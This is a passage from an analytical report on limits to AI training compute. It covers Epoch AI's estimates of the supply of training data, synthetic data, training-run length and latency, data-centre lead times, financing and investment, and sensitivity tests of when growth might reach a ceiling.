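The possible slowdown in chip sales since 2024 could be due to a memory shortage or to customers waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Prices would help distinguish the two explanations. A shortage would raise the prices of memory and existing AI chips, while customers waiting for Rubin would tend to lower the price of existing chips.

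## Estimating the supply of training data

AI companies can pay utilities and chip makers to expand, but money does much less to increase the supply of text written by people, because most of it is a by-product of ordinary internet use. Forecasters therefore treat this text as a stock that training runs will eventually use up.

The best-known estimates come from one group at Epoch AI. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. In a revision with the same main title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028. They raised their estimate of the stock about thirtyfold, but also found that training sets were growing faster than they had first thought.

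### Counting the text on the web

Nobody has a complete copy of the web, so the 2024 version estimates the number of pages in Google's index. The researchers chose 100 words, some common and some rare, then measured what share of pages in a large web sample contained each one and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also 250 billion, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

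Multiplying the number of pages by the average amount of text on each, about 2,000 tokens, gave 510 trillion tokens (130 to 2,100 trillion). A token is about 0.8 English words, so this is roughly 400 trillion words. Words and tokens are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's 2030 analysis puts the stock at 500 trillion words in its summary but 500 trillion tokens in its main text, and the first amount is 25% larger.

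Google's API reports about twice as many results as its website does for the same words. Villalobos and colleagues used the API's numbers, and using the website's would halve their estimate of the stock. Their sample may also contain too much English, and correcting for that could make their estimate of the index up to 2.25 times larger.

Developers discard most web text as repetitive or badly written. FineWeb, a large public dataset, left out about 85% of the tokens its makers started with. On the other hand, developers can train on the same text more than once. The estimate includes both adjustments:

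effective stock = pages × tokens per page × share kept × useful passes

The 2024 version assumes that developers keep 10% to 40% of the text and can usefully train on it up to five times. This gives an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. In the 2030 analysis, Epoch AI assumed a fivefold loss from filtering and a fivefold gain from repetition, which cancel out and leave about 500 trillion tokens.

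### From tokens to FLOP

To turn tokens into a compute ceiling, a forecaster needs to know how large a model to train on them. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a given amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla scaling, after a model they trained. With D tokens, the model should have D/20 parameters, so

training compute = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

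For 500 trillion tokens, this gives 7.5e28 FLOP. The ceiling scales with the square of the stock, so using Google's lower page counts would cut it to a quarter, a difference of one year if compute grows 4x per year. A run of 2e29 FLOP, the limit Epoch AI derived from power constraints, would need about 820 trillion tokens, which is more than the central estimate for all the text on the indexed web.

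Epoch AI's full range for 2030, which includes images, video and sound, is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. This is a factor of 50 in data and 2,500 in compute, or 5.6 years of compute growth at 4x per year. The formula gives 4.8e28 to 1.2e32 FLOP, while Epoch AI published 6e28 to 2e32. The difference is due to rounding, since the formula reproduces the published range when applied to the main text's figures of 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens.

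The top of the range requires several favourable assumptions at once. In its illustration, Epoch AI starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. It doubles the total to allow for growth by 2030, discards 80% and assumes ten passes over the rest, which gives 24 quadrillion. With four passes instead of ten, the compute ceiling would be about one-sixth as high.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also an assumption. Developers often train a smaller model on more data, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. If a developer uses k times the Chinchilla ratio, the ceiling is k times lower:

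training compute = 0.3 × D² / k

Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock of data would last until 2027 if developers used five times the Chinchilla ratio and until 2025 if they used a hundred times that ratio. Epoch AI thought sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might exhaust the data with a tenth of the compute or less, but left this out of its estimate because researchers don't understand well how these models scale.

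Developers can also keep the data fixed and enlarge the model. The scaling law behind the Chinchilla ratio shows what they would gain:

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b

Here loss is the part of the model's prediction error that training can reduce, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Adding parameters shrinks only A / N^a, so the loss can never fall below B / D^b. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, with 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute-optimal training, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They thought this could sustain progress, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years. Developers can therefore still train larger models after reaching the data ceiling, but extra compute becomes less productive.

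### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 version estimated that there were 9 trillion words of high-quality text (4.6 to 17 trillion). The researchers added up the available books, scientific papers and computer code, then assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset, so a shortage of books and papers also limited how much web text they counted.

Later research undermined this assumption by showing that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections. That raised the estimate about fivefold, and evidence that models can learn from repeated text raised it by a further factor of two to five. The revision came mainly from a change in how much text the group considered usable, not in how much it thought existed. In 2022 its median estimate for all text, including low-quality text, was 740 trillion words, more than the roughly 400 trillion it counted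 on the indexed web in 2024.

Faster growth in training sets moved the date in the opposite direction. In 2022 the group found that language datasets grew 1.7x a year, doubling every 15.8 months. In 2024 it used a rate of 2.4x a year. The table separates the two effects with a simple calculation that starts from the largest dataset of October 2022 (2 trillion words) and ignores growth in the stock.

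| Effective stock | Growth of datasets | Date the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 trillion words (2022 version) | 1.7x a year | August 2025 |
| 240 trillion words (2024 version) | 1.7x a year | November 2031 |
| 9 trillion words | 2.4x a year | June 2024 |
| 240 trillion words | 2.4x a year | March 2028 |

The larger stock alone delays the date by more than six years, and faster growth then brings it forward by more than three and a half years. The date in the first row is about a year later than the group's 2022 result, which came from a fuller simulation, but the date in the last row agrees with its 2024 result.

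Both versions also project dataset sizes from compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, the best dataset size is proportional to the square root of training compute, so if compute grows 4x a year, datasets should grow only 2x. For datasets to grow 2.4x a year at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute would have to grow 5.8x. Past growth in datasets was probably faster partly because developers were raising this ratio, which they may not want to do indefinitely.

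The choice of method matters little when the stock is small. In 2022 the group projected with both methods that high-quality text would run out in 2024. For the much larger stock of low-quality text, extrapolating past dataset sizes gave 2032 and the compute method gave 2040. The group warned that the historical trend depended on an unusually large increase in compute over the previous decade. Its 2024 projection gives the two methods equal weight.

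Datasets initially grew at the projected pace. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and a year later Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, 2.4 times as many. But Alibaba's total included text written by earlier models, so the size of a dataset no longer shows how much human text a developer has used.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), the group's summary of the first version, gives about a 20% chance that a lack of data will significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

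### Training on the same text again

The assumption that up to five passes over the same text are useful relies on experiments that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, meaningful gains continue to about 16 passes, and gains stop at 40.

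Newer experiments suggest that this is too generous for large models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes models with 300 million parameters trained on just 200 million tokens. Repeating the data helped at first, but after too many passes the models overfitted, which means they fitted the training text more closely but got worse at predicting new text. In Muennighoff's formula, extra passes can become useless but not harmful, and his group excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

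*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that larger models also overfit faster, based on hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, reduced the overfitting by about 70%, so better training methods can recover some of the loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates from its fitted law that four passes over the data are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio. The recommended number of passes falls as models grow or as developers use more tokens per parameter.

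The models in these experiments were much smaller than frontier models, so the right number of passes for frontier models is uncertain. If it is two instead of five, the compute ceiling falls by a factor of six. A single figure for the effective data stock is also misleading when the value of repeating data depends on the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the number of unique tokens separate from the number of passes, and a forecast could do the same.

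A developer can have enough unique tokens in total and still be short of text on particular subjects. It may have plenty of ordinary web text but little medical text or high-quality code, and would then have to repeat the scarce material far more often than the rest.

### Images, video and private text

Epoch AI estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens gives roughly 400 trillion tokens, and audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion. Adding these to the 500 trillion tokens of text roughly doubles the stock and quadruples the compute ceiling. In its discussion, Epoch AI is more optimistic, suggesting that images and video might each contribute as much as text, which would triple the stock and allow training runs about ten times as large.

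The figure of 22 tokens is a guess within a range of 2 to 290. Meta's Chameleon model used 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate, the same images and videos would amount to 20 quadrillion tokens but contain no more information. A token count is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from pictures. Little research has tested how much pictures improve a model's use of language.

Private text is another possible source. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the exhaustion date by only about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use it on this scale, because that would violate users' privacy and because competing companies control different parts of it.

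### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could replace the data limit with a need for more compute. Epoch AI estimated how much more for a new model trained with ten times as much compute as the older model that generates its data. The older model could make up for the tenfold gap in training compute by using ten times the usual inference compute, which would raise the quality of its output. Generating a token normally takes about 2 operations per parameter, so an older model with N parameters would need about 20N operations per token. The new model would have √10 times as many parameters. At 6 operations per parameter, training it on that token would take 6 × √10 × N, or about 19N operations.

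Generating the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it. Total compute would double, which equals half a year of growth at 4x per year. That delay is small compared with a fixed limit, but the calculation assumes that the quality gain holds for all kinds of text. Epoch AI warned that training heavily on generated text can degrade a model, and that imperfect checking can stop quality from improving however much compute a developer uses. It excluded synthetic data from its range for this reason.

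Rewriting human text is less ambitious and has already worked in a large model. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI found that a model trained once on ten rewordings of the same text answered 28.9% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original. Rewording therefore makes existing text more useful for training, though it doesn't add new facts.

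Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between text and compute. A model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Suppose a developer has a million problems of 200 tokens each, and a model with a trillion parameters makes 1,000 attempts at each problem, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating these attempts and training on all of them would take about 8e25 FLOP, twice the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The problems contain only 200 million tokens, which would support 1.2e16 FLOP of training under Chinchilla scaling.

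More attempts at a problem stop helping once the model solves it reliably, so varied, difficult problems with answers that a computer can check become the scarce resource. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI concluded that compute could keep growing even if human-provided data grew much more slowly than before, and expected specialist data for valuable problems to become more important. An estimate of web text is of little use for judging how much specialist data developers can obtain.

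### The "peak data" claim

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that AI had reached "peak data". He argued that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. He therefore expected an end to pre-training as developers knew it, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

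Sutskever gave no estimate of the stock. The group estimated in 2024 that about 50 to 200 trillion unique tokens of web text would remain after filtering, while the largest known training set had 15 trillion. Unless undisclosed datasets were much larger, developers had not yet run out. Sutskever's argument is stronger as a claim about growth, because the supply of human text can't keep up with datasets that more than double every year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) similarly calls data the true limiting factor, on the grounds that web data grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially. But it treats compute as effectively unbounded, which is hard to reconcile with the limits on power and chips.

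Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, who had shared the stage with Sutskever at the conference, publicly disagreed with him when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. He attributed the model's large improvement partly to better pre-training and said there were no walls in sight. His account is evidence that pre-training could still improve, but he didn't say whether Google had used more human text, more synthetic data or better methods.

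Sutskever himself named synthetic data as one possible successor to pre-training on human text, so the disagreement is largely about how well generated data can replace human text. The rapid recent gains in programming and mathematics are evidence that it can in those fields, but only weak evidence that it can in subjects where good generated data is hard to tell from bad.

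## Adding limits of money and time

Synthetic data can make up for a shortage of text, but it requires more compute, which takes time to build and use. A training run lasts months, a large data centre takes years to build, and investors rarely fund the next step before they have seen what the last one earned. These constraints limit how fast training compute can grow, not how large a training run can eventually be, so they change the date at which developers reach a ceiling on power, chips or data.

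### How long a training run can last

A developer can increase training compute without buying more chips by training for longer. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020, all among the five largest when they came out, and found that training time grew 1.4x a year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x). Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

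Chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way, so a very long run ends with outdated technology. A developer with a fixed deadline can start at once, or wait for better chips and train for less time. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* expresses the tradeoff as

compute per dollar = (T − S) × H(S)

where T is the deadline, S is the start date and H(S) is the speed that a dollar buys at that date. If H grows exponentially at rate g in natural-log units, the best length for the run is

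T − S = 1 / g

With hardware progress alone (g = 0.281), no run should last longer than 42.6 months. Better algorithms shorten the limit. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance 1.35x, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the limit is 8.6 months, or 6.1 to 14.2 months allowing for uncertainty in both rates. If runs keep lengthening 1.4x a year, they will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

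The calculation depends on what developers can change during a run. Epoch AI's earlier report, *The longest training run*, estimated a limit of 1.2 years if developers could upgrade their hardware partway through and less than three months if they couldn't. Epoch AI thought both figures were probably too high, partly because uncertainty favours shorter runs. The newer estimate assumes that developers can add chips as they buy them, so a growing budget gives them no reason to delay the start. If they couldn't add chips during a run, and spending grew 2.5x a year, the limit would fall from 8.6 months to about five.

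The crossing date also depends on the data window. Epoch AI's 2030 analysis used a growth rate of 1.2x a year for training time, based on notable models since 2010. Starting from 100 days in early 2025, training runs would reach 8.6 months around the end of 2027 at 1.4x a year, but not until 2030 at 1.2x.

If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 2.9x a year instead of 4x. After three years, the largest run would be 2.7 times smaller than under the old trend. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would also need more power. A limit on run length doesn't lower Epoch AI's 2e29 FLOP ceiling for 2030, because Epoch AI based the underlying power calculation on runs of about seven months.

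### The latency limit

Training also has a minimum duration, however many chips a developer owns. A model processes its data in batches and updates its parameters after each one, so the batches have to follow one another. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order. Each step involves a short delay, or latency, while chips compute and exchange results:

shortest possible run = number of batches × number of layers × latency per layer

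Epoch AI estimated that a matrix multiplication split across eight chips in one server takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including 9.2 for communication. A layer needs four of these in sequence, and each batch passes through it twice, so the minimum is about 110 microseconds per layer. Epoch AI rounded this up to 120 and assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured size for GPT-4. The largest model that could finish training in nine months would then have 700 trillion parameters and use 6e31 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio. That works out to about 230 million batches, at a tenth of a second each.

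A cluster of that size would also have to pass results between servers. Epoch AI put the latency for 300 million H100s at 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the ceiling to 7e30 FLOP. Its overall range for the ceiling is 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

Larger batches would help because a run would need fewer of them. Epoch AI assumes that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, so with a fixed batch size

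latency ceiling ∝ (run length × batch size / latency)^1.5

Doubling the batch size or halving the latency therefore raises the ceiling by a factor of 2.8, which is nine months of growth at 4x a year. But beyond a critical size, a larger batch barely reduces the number of updates the model needs. Some researchers conjecture that this critical size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. If so, the exponent becomes 2, and halving the latency raises the ceiling fourfold.

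Developers could reduce latency by connecting servers more directly, putting more chips in each server or improving the communication software. They might also use fewer layers. In some experiments, researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models and performance fell only slightly, though this doesn't show that a model trained without those layers would do as well.

The latency limit ranges from 15 to 500 times the 2030 power ceiling. At 4x growth a year, it would take another 2 to 4.5 years to get from that ceiling to the latency limit. Latency is therefore unlikely to stop the trend before about 2032, and a slowdown from any other cause would postpone that date.

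### Lead times for data centres and chip factories

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because large projects take longer to complete.

The argument starts from uncertainty about returns. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a cluster a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion. Investors are unlikely to risk that much at once. They would rather increase compute tenfold, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to continue. The wait between decisions depends on the lead time, the period from planning a project to deploying the model. Edelman and Ho estimate that lead times rise with the size of the investment:

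| Compute investment | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Rent chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

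They conclude from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, there would be a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it around 2035 instead.

The five-year delay is larger than the rule seems to imply. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would delay the cluster by about two years. Edelman and Ho get a longer delay by letting the extra time accumulate from one increase to the next, but they describe this without a formula. They are also inconsistent about the rate. Near the end of the article they say lead times might rise by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", but the rest of the argument uses a year.

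Edelman and Ho raise several other doubts about their own argument. Better benchmarks could let investors estimate returns without waiting for deployment. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, though one to two years is more typical. A government determined to build faster could shorten lead times further. The argument also concerns a company's whole stock of compute, and Edelman and Ho thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if companies devoted a larger share of that stock to training.

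Spending has since grown faster than the trend of 2.2x a year that they expected to slow. At that rate, OpenAI's spending would have risen from $13 billion in mid-2025 to about $29 billion in mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

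A single company can avoid lead times by taking over existing capacity. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This increases Anthropic's compute within months but adds nothing to the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so they still had room to grow this way. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the industry.

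There are signs that the industry as a whole can't expand fast enough. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Long lead times would cause this kind of shortage, but so would an unexpected jump in demand. Much of the capacity that opened in 2026 also came from decisions made in 2024 or earlier, when projects were smaller. The forecast of a slowdown therefore looks wrong for 2026, but the much larger projects due from 2027 to 2030 will test it better.

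### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect AI capabilities, as measured by METR's time horizon.

They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute of their own, and that new ideas may get harder to find. Under these assumptions, algorithmic progress soon settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

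horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

with both growth rates in natural-log units. Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The ratio λ/β is the corresponding effect of experimental compute on algorithmic efficiency. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and horizons both grew at roughly constant rates, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

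This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. The result applies only as long as compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with essentially the same methods. A constant γ gives a straight line on a chart with log scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The line still flattened slightly at the top. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

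They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. With an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, the full multiplier is about 0.89, so compute growth of 4x a year would make horizons grow about 3.4x a year.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute stays close to the old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

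More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth falls to a quarter of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away arrives three years late, and one that was two years away arrives six years late.

If the model includes human researchers as an input, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth only slightly less, by 45% instead of 50%. A decline in γ with scale, which the slight flattening suggests might happen, would have a much larger effect, raising the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

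The greater weakness is the data window. Since 2024, horizons on METR's newer task suite have grown about 17x a year, while OpenAI's computing power has grown around 4x. The model would have predicted horizon growth of about 3.4x. Reasoning training may have increased the benefit of each unit of compute, or driven progress in a way the model leaves out. On the trend since 2024, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in early 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown wouldn't delay that milestone. The proportional relationship might still hold after 2028, but the predicted delays depend on how long horizons are by then.

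### How much money is available

A forecaster can include money in a projection as an endowment, meaning an amount assumed to be available for AI, just as with power or chips. Estimates of this amount vary far more than estimates of power. In the economic model GATE, the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, a figure that Edelman and Ho cite but call dubious. Estimates can be this large because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace much of their labour might justify investments of many trillions.

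Actual spending is far lower. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, or almost 1% of world output. The GATE figure is 25 times that rate. Edelman and Ho note that GATE doesn't explicitly model delays such as construction time, and real investors don't know what the return will be. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

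A more cautious forecast assumes that AI companies can raise only what their results justify. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to the cost of the largest training system:

| Year | Cost of the largest training system if the trend continues |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

The post calls $140 billion borderline plausible, but $770 billion unlikely unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x. A $140 billion system could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP. Reaching 2e29 FLOP at 1.4x a year would take another four years, so a fixed budget from 2028 would delay reaching Epoch AI's 2030 ceiling until about 2032.

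One commenter thought 1.4x a year was too low and suggested 1.56x, because chip makers would keep expanding production and would cut their profit margins if demand stopped growing. At either rate, compute would grow far more slowly than it does now. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth that the post expects between 2022 and 2028 would take 17 years at 1.56x and 23 years at 1.4x. The post's author replied that lower margins would bring only a one-off gain, worth less than three years.

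So far, revenue has grown fast enough to keep investors interested. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. The two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, which inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's, but this can't explain such a large increase.

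Growth may already have slowed during 2026. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again. You and Bye think the surge might be temporary, since it began when coding agents became good enough for widespread use. They compare it with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and then threefold. Even at 3x a year, the two companies' revenue would match the current world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy.

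Revenue is also still small compared with investment. The generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, about a fifth of AI capital spending. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because companies also use AI chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show on social media. But capital spending already takes up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI calculates that if frontier developers use up the spare capacity that other companies now hold, 4x growth in the developers' compute would require total capital spending to more than double every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of current world output.

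### Borrowing against future revenue

AI companies don't have to pay for all this from current revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed a planned $50 billion expansion that it announced in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, and investors had committed much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

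About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company created for this deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can also recover money from the equipment if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, where Google similarly backs the rent.

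The interest rates on the chip debt give some idea of how lenders see the risk. The largest part, $24 billion with Broadcom's support, pays 5.75%, and another $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. The 2.75-percentage-point difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders who receive 8.5% are also repaid last. They still agreed to lend, so some investors will accept direct exposure to an AI company for a moderately higher interest rate.

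Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This is reasonable for the next year or two, though it is based on one company's deals. Broadcom and its partners hope to use the same structure for more than 20 GW through 2028. At the price of the first deal, chips for 20 GW would cost nearly $700 billion. If Broadcom or another supplier had to back the same 87% of the debt, the guarantees would total about $600 billion. Lenders may demand less support once they have seen several years of payments. If they don't, the available money will depend on how much risk a few large suppliers can carry.

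Investors can also change their minds about one company before funding tightens across the market. In April, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Even if investors keep paying, each dollar may buy less progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues this about reinforcement learning (RL), the training method behind recent reasoning models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that developers need 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

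Ord then estimates how much RL compute it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Other researchers estimate that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so matching the step with RL would take about a million times as much RL compute.

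RL produced large gains at first because developers had used so little of it. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord estimated that developers could increase RL compute about 10x before it equalled the compute used for pre-training, and perhaps another 10x after that. This remaining factor of 100 is only a third of the way to a million on a log scale. He therefore expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and thought compute scaling's contribution to AI progress would roughly halve. He left open that a new method might take over, as RL did.

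If developers scale inference instead, they pay more each time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for a training run once and can spread that cost over all their customers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of Ord's analysis but argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly and that his RL estimates rest on little data.

Ord also doubts that buying more compute reliably produces proportionally more revenue. OpenAI had published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and presented the growth in compute as a cause of the growth in revenue. Ord found this hard to believe, because under the usual scaling laws a developer has to double compute about 20 times to halve a model's prediction error. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. OpenAI's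 revenue tripled again between August 2025 and August 2026, and the company planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. But this fits both explanations, so it doesn't show that additional compute would have brought in additional revenue.

The LessWrong reply *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* argues that progress would remain fast even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of GDP. Algorithms improve about 3x a year and hardware 1.4x, so effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if experimental compute grew more slowly. But in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if compute grew only 1.4x a year, algorithmic efficiency would also grow only about 1.4x a year, and a tenfold increase in effective compute would take 3.5 years.

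## Testing how far the ceiling depends on the choices

A predicted slowdown may depend on the assumed growth rate, power supply, length of training runs and patience of investors. Forecasters can test which of these choices matter by changing them and recording how much the prediction changes. They can change one number, vary everything together, or repeat the forecast from past dates.

### Changing one input at a time

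The central case starts from 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025, Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. If compute grows 4.2x a year and the ceiling is 2e29 FLOP, the trend reaches the ceiling after 4.2 years, in September 2029. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low value | High value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 3.3x a year: 5.0 years | 5.3x a year: 3.6 years | 1.4 years |
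| Ceiling | 1e28 FLOP: 2.1 years | 5e30 FLOP: 6.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Starting compute | 2.5e26 FLOP: 4.7 years | 1e27 FLOP: 3.7 years | 1.0 year |

The three growth rates are the frontier estimates of 3.3x after 2018 with the AlphaGo systems, 4.2x after 2018 without them, and 5.3x since 2010. The low ceiling is half the bottom of Epoch AI's range for power, and the high ceiling is the top of its range for chips. The higher starting value allows for an undisclosed training run twice the size of Grok 4's.

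The ceiling has the largest effect because its range is so wide, with 5e30 being 500 times 1e28. A tenfold increase in the ceiling adds only 1.6 years, about as much as the entire range of growth rates. The results of this kind of test therefore depend on the ranges a forecaster chooses as well as on the inputs themselves, and a carelessly wide range makes an input look important.

Epoch AI tested how far its own projections depended on their inputs in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It projected how many notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP from six inputs, including investment, hardware price-performance and training time. The test showed that an input's influence can depend on the date being projected. At first the result depended heavily on how many models developers train near the frontier, but by 2030 this hardly mattered because the projected frontier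 was far above 1e26 FLOP.

Hardware and training time had little effect because their ranges spanned only a factor of 3 to 10. Epoch AI put the range for investment in 2030 at a factor of about 300, although its scenarios for the largest cluster run from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33. It also acknowledged that the inputs might affect each other, which changing one input at a time can't reveal. For example, heavy investment could speed up hardware progress, which could in turn make long training runs less attractive.

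### A grid of growth rates and ceilings

A grid combines every growth rate with every ceiling. It needs no assumptions about probability, and readers can look up the combination they believe.

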